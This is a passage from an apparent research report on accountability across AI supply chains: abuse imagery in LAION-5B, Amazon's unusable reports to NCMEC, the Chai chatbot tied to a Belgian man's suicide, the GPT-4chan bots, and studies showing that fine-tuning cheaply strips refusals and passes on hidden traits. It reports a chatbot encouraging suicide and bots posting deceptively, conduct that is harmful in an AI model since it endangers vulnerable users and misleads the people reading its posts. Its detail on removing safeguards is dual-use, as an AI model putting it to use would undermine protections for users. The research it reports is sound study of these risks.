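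The researchers sent links to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing service, which fetched and checked the pictures itself. They passed any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view such material. Hash lists contain only images that somebody has already found, so Thiel also used nearest-neighbour search. A model can describe each picture by a long series of numbers, so that pictures with similar content get similar numbers. The search found entries whose numbers were close to those of the confirmed matches, and the researchers put these entries through the same checks. In one part of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 further candidates, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.

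The team identified 3,226 suspected items, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them. Both numbers are probably too low, because about 30 per cent of the addresses the team tested no longer worked and no hash list is complete. Thiel guessed that the real total might be two to five times what he had found.

### How far the correction travelled

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg, although Stanford had known about them for weeks or even months. Stanford had sent the addresses to the Canadian centre and its American counterpart, which could ask websites to take the pictures down. That was a direct way to help the victims, but it left out the one organisation that could correct the dataset. The complaint is fair, since LAION could have acted sooner if it had known. But the reply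 to the August 2022 report had taken seven months, so an early warning might not have brought a quick response.

On 30 August 2024, eight months after the withdrawal, LAION released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. LAION had computed hashes of all the dataset's images in early 2023 to stop attackers from swapping the pictures behind the links. From then on, it had one of the two lists needed to search for abuse imagery, while child-protection organisations had the other. LAION did not compare the lists until 2024, when it found and removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008.

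The comparison also qualifies Thiel's claim that expert advice would have caught every known image. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that LAION was already working with in 2023, supplied 2.2 million hashes, which matched only 18 links. The Canadian centre's 14 million hashes matched 1,129. If LAION had consulted only the foundation, it would have missed nearly all of these links, at least with exact hashes.

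Many of the 2,236 links were probably dead. The number is an upper limit only on images that LAION's partners had listed by July 2024, and exact hashes would not have found altered copies. LAION argues that this limit refutes estimates of many thousands, but Thiel's higher guess measures something different because it allowed for pictures that had gone offline or were hard to classify.

Publishing a list of the links deleted from a public dataset would tell people where to find the abuse imagery. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time, so anyone with an old copy can delete whatever is missing from the new version without learning which entries were illegal. LAION urged people to do this in a notice on its website, but some people with old copies may never see it. People must state their affiliation to get the new version, so LAION will have some idea of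 whom to warn if another fault appears.

LAION also strongly advises against using the dataset in industry or in finished products, as it did for the original. The dataset's licence permits both, so a trainer can ignore the advice without breaking any agreement.

### Why the models stayed as they were

LAION's changes to the dataset did not change Stable Diffusion. Training makes small adjustments to a model's parameters as it works through the images, and the finished model runs without the images. No part of the model corresponds to a particular dataset entry that somebody could find and delete. To be sure of removing an image's influence, a trainer has to train again without that image. Existing copies of the old model still keep the old parameters, and fine-tuners who start from those copies build on them.

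Cleaning the dataset stops the curator from directing more people to pictures of real victims, but it does not address a second hazard, which is a model that can produce new abusive images. The 2,236 links may have contributed little to that ability. The Stanford report concludes that the abuse images probably influenced the models' output, though not necessarily drastically. In the interview with Hendrix, Thiel put much of the responsibility on the trainers' broader choices about what kinds of picture to include, and said that most of the harm lay in the models.

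He therefore recommended that platforms and developers withdraw models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Version 1.5 nevertheless stayed on Hugging Face until Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, one day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway as calling this a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained. David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked the company days earlier why the model was still available. His question may have prompted the removal, but Runway did not say so.

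It had also been unclear who had the authority to withdraw the model. During an earlier dispute over who owned it, recorded in Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face received a takedown request. The platform replied that it did not know what agreements existed between Runway and Stability AI, and asked both to explain. When Runway later acted, it could remove only its own page. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, another hosting platform continued to offer the model and hundreds of derivatives. A spokesperson for that platform said it had no knowledge of the training data and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

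### Who could have prevented it

The table shows where the parties stood before Stanford published its findings.

| Party | Duty | Information | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | By its own account, committed from the start to removing illegal content | Knew that its filters were imperfect; had image hashes from early 2023 but had not obtained lists to compare them with | Could filter before release and withdraw its own copies later |
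| Trainers of Stable Diffusion | Unclear in law, which rarely considers a few illegal images among billions | Had LAION's estimates of which pictures were explicit | Could leave those entries out, and could decide whether to release a model |
| Hugging Face | Its own content guidelines | Had the August 2022 report; a senior employee believed that searches had found nothing | Could remove the dataset or the model from its site |
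| Child-protection organisations | Getting abuse images off the internet is part of their mission | Had the hash lists | Could ask websites to remove pictures, but could not edit the dataset |

Before the release, LAION came close to having all three. It had made a commitment, it controlled the filters, and it could have asked for the hash lists that it obtained in 2024. Its failure to ask looks more like an oversight by one organisation than an accountability gap. The trainers made the problem worse by leaving in entries that LAION's software had marked as explicit. They also relied on a curator that had advised against using its data in products. Each side relied on the other to make a check, as in Leveson's boundary areas, and they had no regular channel through which they might have discovered this. Rismani and colleagues also found that such channels were missing.

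After the release, Thiel had the information but no control over the dataset or the models. LAION could correct its own copy of the dataset but not a model that others had trained, and Runway could not recall copies already downloaded. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* likewise says that the data is hard to clean or recall when no central authority hosts it.

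### Amazon's million reports

Before training its models, Amazon compared billions of items from the public web with hashes of known abuse images and removed any matches. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) says it found 1,098,047 items of possible abuse imagery in 2025. It reported all of them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearinghouse that Congress set up to collect such reports and share them with the police. Amazon says it knows of no case in which its models have produced abuse images.

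Amazon's reports contained almost no information about where the pictures came from, which NCMEC needs in order to have them taken down or help the police find an offender. The head of NCMEC's reporting service called the reports "inactionable" in a Bloomberg investigation that also appeared in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Other companies that reported material from their training data had sent far fewer reports, with enough detail for the police to use.

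Amazon said it did not have the details "because of how this data is sourced". NCMEC gave the Senate a less flattering account, published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation, Presses Tech* (2026), in which an Amazon representative had said that the systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information about the underlying content". By April 2026 Amazon had nevertheless found web addresses for at least some of the confirmed images, so part of the missing information was recoverable. LAION-5B was better in this one respect because every entry was a link, so researchers who found a match also knew where the picture was.

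Amazon had also set its matching threshold very loosely to avoid missing abuse images. When its staff later reviewed the matches, they found that 99.60 per cent were false alarms. They confirmed only 4,376 items as abuse images, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. The loose threshold made sense for filtering, because a trainer with billions of pictures loses almost nothing by discarding a million harmless ones. It was a poor choice for reporting, because each false alarm adds work for an organisation trying to find children in danger. Amazon used the same threshold for both control actions, although mistakes in them had very different consequences. In STPA terms, removing the images was safe, but reporting every match without review was an unsafe control action.

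### A checkbox with several meanings

The reports also misled the public, because NCMEC's form had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI" that companies ticked for different things. Some had found an AI-generated image, others had a user who asked a chatbot for one, and Amazon had found old photographs in training data. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in half a year, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images "flooding the Internet". About 380,000 of them came from Amazon, and none of those concerned an AI-generated image. The newspaper published a correction the next day, but it mentioned only generated images and attempts to create them, as Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out. The misunderstanding lasted until Bloomberg's investigation in January 2026.

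Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied how companies report such material, wrote to NCMEC on the day the investigation appeared. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* argues that NCMEC had known for at least a year that companies used the box inconsistently and that it should redesign the form. NCMEC replied that it had learned about the false alarms only a week earlier and was already modernising its reporting system, but that any form's usefulness depends on what companies enter. Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its hash. Pfefferkorn faults both organisations, because Amazon could have explained its reports in a few sentences at the outset and NCMEC had seen Amazon's volume rise from an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000.

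The criticism of the form is convincing, because a separate box for training data would have prevented the misreading even if Amazon had supplied nothing else. However, the box would not have made the reports useful to the police. Later figures somewhat qualify Pfefferkorn's further conclusion that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse images. Excluding Amazon, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports about people who possessed, made or tried to make such images, compared with 67,000 AI-related reports of every kind in 2024.

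These mistaken beliefs mattered because legislators relied on the same numbers. The press release for a Senate bill on abuse images in AI training cited the New York Times story as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading. Grassley (2026) wrote to NCMEC in March 2026, a month after the facts became public, and still listed 440,419 AI-related reports from the first half of 2025 directly after a passage about offenders who use AI to alter pictures of children.

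Unlike LAION and the trainers who downloaded its data, Amazon and NCMEC knew each other well. Amazon helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, and NCMEC says it had told the company clearly that the reports were of no use. But NCMEC had no power to insist on better ones. American law requires online services to report abuse material when they become aware of it but, as Grassley notes in his letter, does not specify what a report must contain. Amazon therefore had no legal duty to keep or pass on the information NCMEC needed to trace the images.

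Amazon has since changed its practice. By August 2026 its staff were checking matches from the public web before reporting them, and its reports included web addresses and the files, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). The committee credits the inquiry that Grassley opened in April, but NCMEC had already noticed significant improvement early in the year, so the press coverage in January may have contributed as much as the inquiry.

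## From trainer to product maker: two bots built on GPT-J

LAION advised against using its dataset in products, but its licence allowed that use. EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteer researchers training and publishing language models, gave similar advice one step further downstream. In 2021 it released GPT-J, an open-weight model with about six billion parameters. One bot built on GPT-J was Eliza, a companion chatbot that a Belgian man talked to for six weeks before he died by suicide. Another, GPT-4chan, wrote tens of thousands of posts on an internet forum as a prank.

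### A warning attached to the weights

GPT-J takes text and predicts what comes next. EleutherAI trained it on the Pile, a text collection EleutherAI had compiled, which contains a good deal of profanity and abuse. EleutherAI did not train the model to follow instructions or refuse requests, so GPT-J can continue abusive text as fluently as harmless text.

In the model card on Hugging Face, *GPT-J 6B*, EleutherAI writes that the model "is not intended for deployment without fine-tuning, supervision, and/or moderation". It adds that GPT-J is not a product, asks users to evaluate the risks of their own use, and recommends that a person filter the output before publication. The makers of the two bots may have read a milder version. The current card compares GPT-J with ChatGPT, so EleutherAI must have written that comparison after November 2022, several months after GPT-4chan appeared.

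EleutherAI's *gpt-j-6b* page lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model for any purpose. A developer who ignores the model card therefore breaks no agreement.

Some developers never see the warning. ainize's *gpt-j-6B-float16*, a copy of the model on the same platform, has a description of only 99 bytes, about one sentence. Microsoft's model catalogue offers a GPT-J derivative, Hugging Face's *koboldai-gpt-j-6b-adventure*, and refers readers to another page for its limitations and biases.

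### An app that rewarded long conversations

Chai Research, a company in Palo Alto with a handful of employees, runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The app had about five million users in March 2023.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai adapted GPT-J. Chai started from a version that another developer had already fine-tuned on light novels, erotica and annotated literature, according to the *Lit-6B* model card on Hugging Face. Chai preferred this kind of text because ordinary dialogue data had made its chatbots bland.

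The company then trained a second, smaller model on records of its users' conversations to score possible replies by how likely the user was to keep writing, or to accept the reply without asking for a different one. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, usually four, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. In a 30-day test on new users, the best version of the scoring model raised retention by about 30 per cent compared with the same chatbot without it.

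Chai judged its chatbots by the length of conversations, requests for a different reply, star ratings and the share of users who came back. It could not reliably tell from these measures whether a conversation was harming someone. A distressed person who wrote to the bot morning and night would have counted as a success. In STPA terms, Chai received far more feedback than EleutherAI did, but it built its process model around engagement.

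Irvine and colleagues do not mention Eliza, and the man may have talked to a different version of the model. But Chai's role in shaping the model is not disputed. Thomas Rialan, a co-founder of Chai, said in Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's work. The AI Incident Database, in *Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot*, likewise names Chai as developer and deployer. One news headline it lists wrongly attributes the conversations to ChatGPT, whose maker, OpenAI, had no part in this supply chain.

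### The death in Belgium and Chai's response

The Belgian newspaper La Libre published the widow's account on 28 March 2023. Her husband, a father in his thirties, had become increasingly anxious about climate change and confided in Eliza. La Libre read their conversations. According to Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* (2023), the chatbot almost always went along with his reasoning and did not try to dissuade him when he shared suicidal thoughts.

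The claim that the chatbot caused his death rests on the family's account. His widow is convinced he would still be alive without Eliza, and the psychiatrist who treated him agrees. But he had a history of psychological difficulties, and his widow had worried about his state of mind before the intense conversations began. The chatbot's messages to him cannot show what he would have done without it.

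The evidence about the app's safeguards is firmer, because journalists tested them. For De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), reporters created their own character on Chai and posed as a depressed user. The chatbot encouraged suicide, and the app never suggested contacting a helpline or any other service. The app did have a filter for sexually explicit content, which users could turn off.

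The reporters sent Rialan a screenshot. A few days later he replied with one of his own, showing that users who mentioned suicide now saw a message directing them to an aid organisation. William Beauchamp, another co-founder, told Vice that the team had "worked around the clock" on the feature after hearing of the death. De Standaard points out that most social networks already had something similar. Chai's speed suggests it could have added the message much earlier.

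When Vice tested the app after the change, the chatbot still gave dangerous information about suicide when explicitly asked. Beauchamp had described the new feature as a helpful text displayed underneath the conversation. Such a text may lead someone to seek help, but it does not stop the model from writing a harmful reply. The newspapers' tests were too small to show how often this happened, but they show that nothing reliably blocked such replies.

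### Thirty thousand posts on 4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher known for YouTube videos explaining new papers, had used GPT-J the year before. He fine-tuned it on posts from /pol/, a board with a reputation for racism and conspiracy theories on the anonymous forum 4chan. The training data contained 134.5 million posts spanning three and a half years, according to *This breaches every principle of human research ethics* (Mellor, 2022). Antonis Papasavva, a doctoral student at University College London, and his colleagues had collected the posts for research and published them as a dataset titled *Raiders of the Lost Kek*.

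Kilcher then let bots running the model post on /pol/ without telling anyone what they were. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) reports that nine of them wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, more than a tenth of all posts on the board that day. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) says that users identified the bots after a few days, but Kilcher adjusted them and sent them back in. The bots wrote about 30,000 posts over the whole experiment. These figures come from Kilcher, who revealed the experiment in a video on 3 June 2022.

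Kilcher also published the model on Hugging Face. In its model card, he predicted that it would produce hate speech and strongly advised against deploying it unless the user understood its behaviour well and strictly limited its scope and duration. His own bots had already posted on a public forum. Kilcher could argue that he had limited the time and the number of posts, but the people who read the posts had no say in those limits.

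Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student who criticised the project, told Vice that GPT-3, OpenAI's larger model, had guardrails against this kind of use, so Kilcher had to turn to GPT-J. OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own machines and could refuse a customer, but EleutherAI had no such control over people who had downloaded its model.

### Hugging Face and the critics

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release. The company was working on a way to restrict access to sensitive models, but it wasn't ready, and staff later said they should have asked him to wait. At first Hugging Face kept the model available, provided that the model card and the video carried clear warnings and that visitors could not run the model on the page. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, defended this decision in *Decision to Post*, a discussion that Cramer had opened as KCramer. He called the posts on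 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate" but thought researchers could learn from the model.

Critics in the same discussion pointed out that people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times. Hugging Face hurriedly introduced its access restrictions and soon afterwards blocked downloads altogether. In *Conditions for availability*, Kilcher, writing as ykilcher, asked what would make the model acceptable. A staff member replied that the company could not find a licence or access procedure that would limit the model to researchers. By then other people had put copies elsewhere, so, as with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the platform could withdraw only its own copy.

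Kilcher called the project a prank. He repeatedly asked his critics for a concrete example of harm that someone could not have caused with GPT-2, the original GPT-J or a list of swear words. He also noted that he had not released the code for the bots and that users of /pol/ expect foul language. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a researcher in medical AI safety, objected that he had experimented on people without their consent, on a forum that many teenagers use. Os Keyes, a doctoral researcher at the University of Washington, thought it was enough that anyone could foresee the harm.

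Kilcher was right that nobody in this exchange documented an injury to a particular person. But his test would let a developer continue until someone got hurt, and hazard analysis exists to find dangerous conditions before then. Andrey Kurenkov adds in The Gradient (2022) that publishing a finished model, even without the bot code, spared others the work of making one.

Kilcher's argument for the model's scientific value was weaker. He emphasised that it scored slightly better than GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. Kurenkov replied that both models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, because the test uses common misconceptions as wrong answers. Fine-tuning may have raised GPT-4chan's score just by making its answers more random.

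In a statement that 360 people had signed by 5 July, Stanford professors Liang and Reich (2022) accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it, but condemned Kilcher for deceptively posting his model's output. Papasavva signed the statement. Like EleutherAI, he had supplied a component that Kilcher used, and he could do little except object afterwards.

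### Advice as a control action

EleutherAI's model card is a control action, but nothing enforces it, and nobody who downloads the model has to report back. EleutherAI could learn about Eliza and GPT-4chan from the news, but by then the bots had already reached people.

The card's wording is also weak, because a developer who only fine-tunes GPT-J has complied with the sentence about "fine-tuning, supervision, and/or moderation". Chai and Kilcher both fine-tuned their models, which helped make Chai's more emotional and Kilcher's more hateful. Fine-tuning is a safeguard only if the developer trains for safer behaviour, and the card does not specify that. Its other recommendation, a human filter, is clearer but hardly feasible for a live chat app with millions of users. Instructions to test the product with simulated users in distress, and to connect real ones with help, would have suited Chai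 better.

Neither case is mainly an accountability gap. Chai had taken responsibility for how its chatbots behaved, held the conversations on its own systems and could change the app within days, but it failed to look for a foreseeable danger. Kilcher knew what his model would write and controlled every bot.

The two would have responded differently to a better warning, though. Rialan told De Standaard that the company never meant to harm anyone, and a careless company may act on clear instructions, especially if someone follows up. Kilcher had himself written a stronger warning than EleutherAI's, so further advice would probably have made no difference. Only someone with the power to refuse, such as the forum, can stop a deliberate provocation. Kilcher said that 4chan eventually blocked him.

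### What EleutherAI could have done

The easiest improvement would have been for EleutherAI to keep contact details for developers who downloaded GPT-J. One engineer whom Widder and Nafus interviewed liked downloads that required an email address for this reason. EleutherAI could then have sent Chai safety instructions, or at least asked what it was building, although a developer who started from someone else's derivative might never have appeared on the list. A stricter licence could have required basic safeguards and banned undisclosed bots, but enforcing it would have meant finding violations and perhaps going to court, which is a lot to ask of volunteers. EleutherAI could also have trained the model to refuse some requests, though later fine-tuning can weaken such refusals.

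Keeping the weights private would have given EleutherAI real control, but the project would have lost its main benefit. Open weights let researchers outside the largest companies examine a model's parameters, repeat one another's experiments and adapt the model without asking permission. Hugging Face's block on GPT-4chan had a similar drawback, since it also shut out people who wanted to evaluate the model. Kilcher was also right that other open models already existed, so withholding GPT-J would not have ruled out a hateful bot. On balance the release seems defensible, but EleutherAI could have kept the benefits of open weights while asking for an email address and giving more specific advice.

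Some trainers now do more before they release weights. In 2025 OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for dangerous biology and hacking tasks to estimate how dangerous others could make them, then published the weights under the same licence as GPT-J. That year EleutherAI worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of training data. Such filtering would not have stopped Kilcher, who supplied his own training data.

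Older models and models without safety training also remain in use. NVIDIA's *GPT-J*, a guide to the company's 2026 fine-tuning software, still covers the GPT-J model, and Hugging Face's page for the model has recorded more than 276,000 downloads in one month. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, on Hugging Face, a user announces two new models trained on posts from 4chan boards other than /pol/. The user built them on versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small that Meta and Mistral publish without training them to refuse requests.

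## From trainer to fine-tuner: safeguards lost and traits passed on

EleutherAI had not trained GPT-J to refuse requests, so Chai and Kilcher had no refusals to damage. Trainers of chat models now usually add refusals before release, so a fine-tuner who starts with one may expect to keep them. But further training can badly weaken refusals, even if the new data is harmless and the model still does its job well. Training on another model's output can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. Either way, the fine-tuner may pass along a model that behaves differently from the one the trainer tested.

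### Why harmless training weakens refusals

A language model that has only learned to predict text will complete instructions for making a poison as readily as a cake recipe. To prevent this, the trainer shows the model many harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusts its parameters to make those refusals more likely. Afterwards, trainers often reward the answers that human reviewers prefer. These steps teach the model a tendency to refuse, not a list of forbidden topics, and that tendency depends on the same parameters as the model's grammar and general knowledge.

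Fine-tuning adjusts those parameters again. For each new example, the training program computes −log p(answer | question), where p is the probability the model assigns to the desired answer, and it changes the parameters to minimise the total. If all the examples are helpful replies to innocent questions, the total does not depend on how the model handles harmful questions, so its refusals can deteriorate without increasing the total.

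Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data isn't meant to. They fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Both models became more harmful. Removing refusals deliberately takes far less data, and ten harmful examples costing under 20 cents were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The problem therefore also affects closed models, since OpenAI kept GPT-3.5 Turbo's parameters on its own machines and ran the fine-tuning for its customers.

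Qi and colleagues give the example of a developer who fine-tunes a chat model into a study aid for high-school students. The developer trusts the model's original refusals and takes no further precautions. If fine-tuning has weakened those refusals, the students may discover this before the developer does.

### Similar data or a fragile last step

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why refusals are so easy to lose. The researchers suspected that refusals weaken most when the fine-tuner's data resembles the data from which the model learned to refuse. Companies rarely publish that data, so the researchers took a version of Llama 2 without safety training and trained it themselves on up to 7,700 harmful prompts with suitable replies. They trained some versions on the prompts most similar to the later fine-tuning task and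 others on the least similar.

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions and answers, harmful responses rose from 7.0 to 44.7 per cent in the model whose safety training used 5,000 similar prompts, and from 6.7 to 39.7 per cent in the one trained on 5,000 dissimilar prompts. Among models fine-tuned on harmless data without any added defence, the gap was largest for a bigger version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to summarise conversations. It gave harmful responses to 80.3 per cent of requests after similar safety training and 70.0 per cent after dissimilar training. Similarity may explain only part of that gap, because the versions with similar training were already worse before fine-tuning, at 16.7 against 10.3 per cent on average. Nor does it explain most of the damage, which was severe in every version.

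Hsiung and colleagues advise trainers to keep their safety data private, because an attacker could imitate it to break the model's refusals more effectively. That would also prevent an honest fine-tuner from checking whether a new dataset is too similar to the safety data.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, looked for the cause inside the model. They fine-tuned newer chat models from Meta and Alibaba on as few as 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, another public instruction dataset. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models complied with before and after training on harmless data. The two studies used different judges and training settings, so rates can be compared only within each study.

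| Study and model | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsiung and colleagues: Llama 2 7B with 7,700 safety prompts | Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 3.3% | 32.3% |
| Same model | 16,000 conversations with summaries | 3.3% | 29.7% |
| Guo and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Alpaca, 100 examples | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Same model | Dolly, 100 examples | 6.2% | 66.9% |
| Guo and colleagues: Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Alpaca, 100 examples | 7.3% | 63.6% |
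| Same model | Dolly, 100 examples | 7.3% | 73.6% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests but no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. When they copied the original model's final-layer activity into the fine-tuned model just as it began its reply, they restored 96.9 per cent of the original's preference for refusing over complying. Starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also helped, and in one version of Llama it cut harmful responses from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent without retraining. Such a short phrase could hardly have restored the model's knowledge of what is harmful if fine-tuning had erased it.

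The researchers also measured how sensitive the refusals were to small changes in the parameters. They used the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which shows how strongly the probability of an answer responds to a parameter change in the most sensitive direction. In part of the final layer, fine-tuning made refusals 11.2 times as sensitive, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. This fits the scores, in which refusals collapsed and other abilities declined much less.

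This explanation is compatible with the one about similar data. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 fine-tuning examples that should have interfered least with safety, but more than 52 per cent of Llama 3.1's responses were still harmful. Careful selection reduces the damage, but a fine-tuner cannot rely on it. A trainer also cannot solve the problem by adding more safety training of the same kind. One version of Llama 3.1 with 256 extra safety examples gave no harmful responses before fine-tuning, but 85.7 per cent of its responses were harmful afterwards.

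The method of fine-tuning matters too. Many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. After 100 examples with LoRA, Llama 3.1 gave harmful responses to only 2.4 per cent of requests, slightly fewer than before fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, it did so for 44.8 per cent. Over the same training, its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 68.6 to 65.3 per cent, and its score on a reading test rose. A fine-tuner who checked only those abilities would have had little reason for concern.

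Guo and colleagues tested only two models, of seven to eight billion parameters, in English, so the rates may differ for other models and languages. The effect also varies by subject. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) examined three specialised models and found weakened safety in those for code and mathematics but not in the medical one. The model in the pharmacy example might therefore have kept its safeguards, but the developer could find out only by testing.

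### Fourteen models from Hugging Face

These experiments used models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, instead tested models that other people had published. In January 2026, the two researchers searched Hugging Face for derivatives of four popular models with one to two billion parameters and found 2,688. They kept the 1,298 whose model cards contained certain words about fine-tuning or safety, and used a language model to check what those cards documented. Most cards described the task, but only 362 identified the training data and only 147 mentioned any safety aim or measure.

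Han and Takahashi chose 14 varied models from those with better-documented cards, all in Meta's Llama 3.2 or Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Two are aligned originals, used as the baseline, and one is the raw Llama model from before its safety training. The other 11 are derivatives. Six of their cards include some kind of safety note, though in one the fine-tuner only reports having removed the refusals.

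The researchers ran 15 public tests with a total of 12,538 prompts and combined the results into four scores out of 100, for general safety, refusal to help with cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless requests, and knowledge and reasoning. The Llama group's average safety score was 4.9 points below the aligned original's, but the group includes the raw model, which is not a derivative. Without the raw model, the average drop is about 3.1 points. The Qwen derivatives scored 0.7 points higher on safety than their original, but 20.1 points lower on willingness to answer harmless requests.

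Results for individual models varied widely around the averages. Sushi-Coder, a programming model, lost 13.5 points on safety, while a Qwen derivative for operating software tools gained 18.5. The Qwen derivative gained because it refused more requests in general, both dangerous and harmless, and its score for answering harmless ones fell by 29.7 points.

Safety notes were a poor guide to whether a model gained or lost points. Aegis-SFT-DPO, a Llama derivative trained on a content-safety dataset and with a note about it, lost 14.2 points, while Vikhr-Instruct, which had no note, gained 6.2.

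The scores are rough. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three gave the same label to only 22.4 per cent of them, less than the 25 per cent expected from three coin tosses. The measure also seems to miss a good deal, since two derivatives whose makers had deliberately weakened the refusals lost only 1.9 and 2.7 points. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, though drops of 13 or 14 points deserve attention. Because Han and Takahashi selected the models by hand, the averages also cannot show how common the problem is on Hugging Face.

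### A patch from the original model

Han and Takahashi also tried to restore the lost safety without retraining. They gave the aligned original a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the numbers by which the model represents each prompt internally. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average produces a direction, v, that roughly separates the two. The patch then changes selected parameter matrices W in every derivative of that original by

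ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

where vᵀW picks out the part of the matrix's output that already points along v, and λ sets how much to strengthen it. For the small models λ was 0.2, so the patch amplified that part by a fifth. Computing the direction took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor, and anyone can then reuse the patch on other derivatives of the same original.

In the Llama group, the patch raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the aligned original's 55.8. But it recovered only 55 per cent of the loss in the average of all four scores, and three Llama derivatives got worse overall. In the Qwen group it recovered 36 per cent, and the models became slightly less willing to answer harmless requests. Tests on larger models were less encouraging. On derivatives of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the patch added 1.3 points to safety. On derivatives of a Qwen model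 with 27 billion parameters, it added 5.6 points to safety but took 7.6 from willingness to answer harmless requests.

The prompts used to compute the direction and those used for scoring came from the same 15 collections, so the patch may do less for other kinds of request. The judges also sometimes changed their label even though the beginning of the answer had hardly changed. The patch looks useful as a partial repair that takes little effort, but a company would have to test each model to know whether it had helped.

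### Deploy, block or patch

Han and Takahashi describe how a company might decide whether to use a model fine-tuned by a third party. Suppose a small software firm wants an assistant for its website and has found several derivatives on Hugging Face. The firm first identifies the aligned model each derivative was built from, which is harder if the fine-tuner has not disclosed it. It runs the same tests on the original and the derivative, applies the patch made for that model family, and tests again. It then deploys the derivative as it is, deploys the patched version, or blocks the derivative.

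The researchers leave the standard to each company. If this firm accepts any model whose overall score is at most one point below the original's, Han and Takahashi's results would lead to these decisions:

| Derivative | Safety compared with original | Overall compared with original | Overall change from patch | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +3.0 | −1.8 | Deploy without the patch |
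| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | −3.8 | +5.7 | Patch and deploy |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −14.3 | +6.5 | Block |
| Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −13.8 | +0.1 | Block |

A firm that patched every model by default would have made Vikhr-Instruct slightly worse and still released Sushi-Coder with most of its faults. Han and Takahashi accept an untested patch only for low-stakes uses or as a stopgap until someone can test the model.

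The rule in this example is also too simple. The Qwen derivative that refused so many harmless requests scored only 0.9 points below its original overall, so it would have passed. A sensible firm would set a separate minimum for each score and add questions like those its customers ask.

### Traits that filters cannot see

Fine-tuning can also add traits the fine-tuner did not intend. Many developers train a "student" model on text written by another model, the "teacher", a practice called distillation. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect they named subliminal learning.

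Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and had it produce material on another subject, such as sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. A second student was fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the first student was more likely than the second to name the owl. The researchers also found the effect when the teacher produced program code or written-out reasoning, and when the trait was a tendency towards harmful behaviour.

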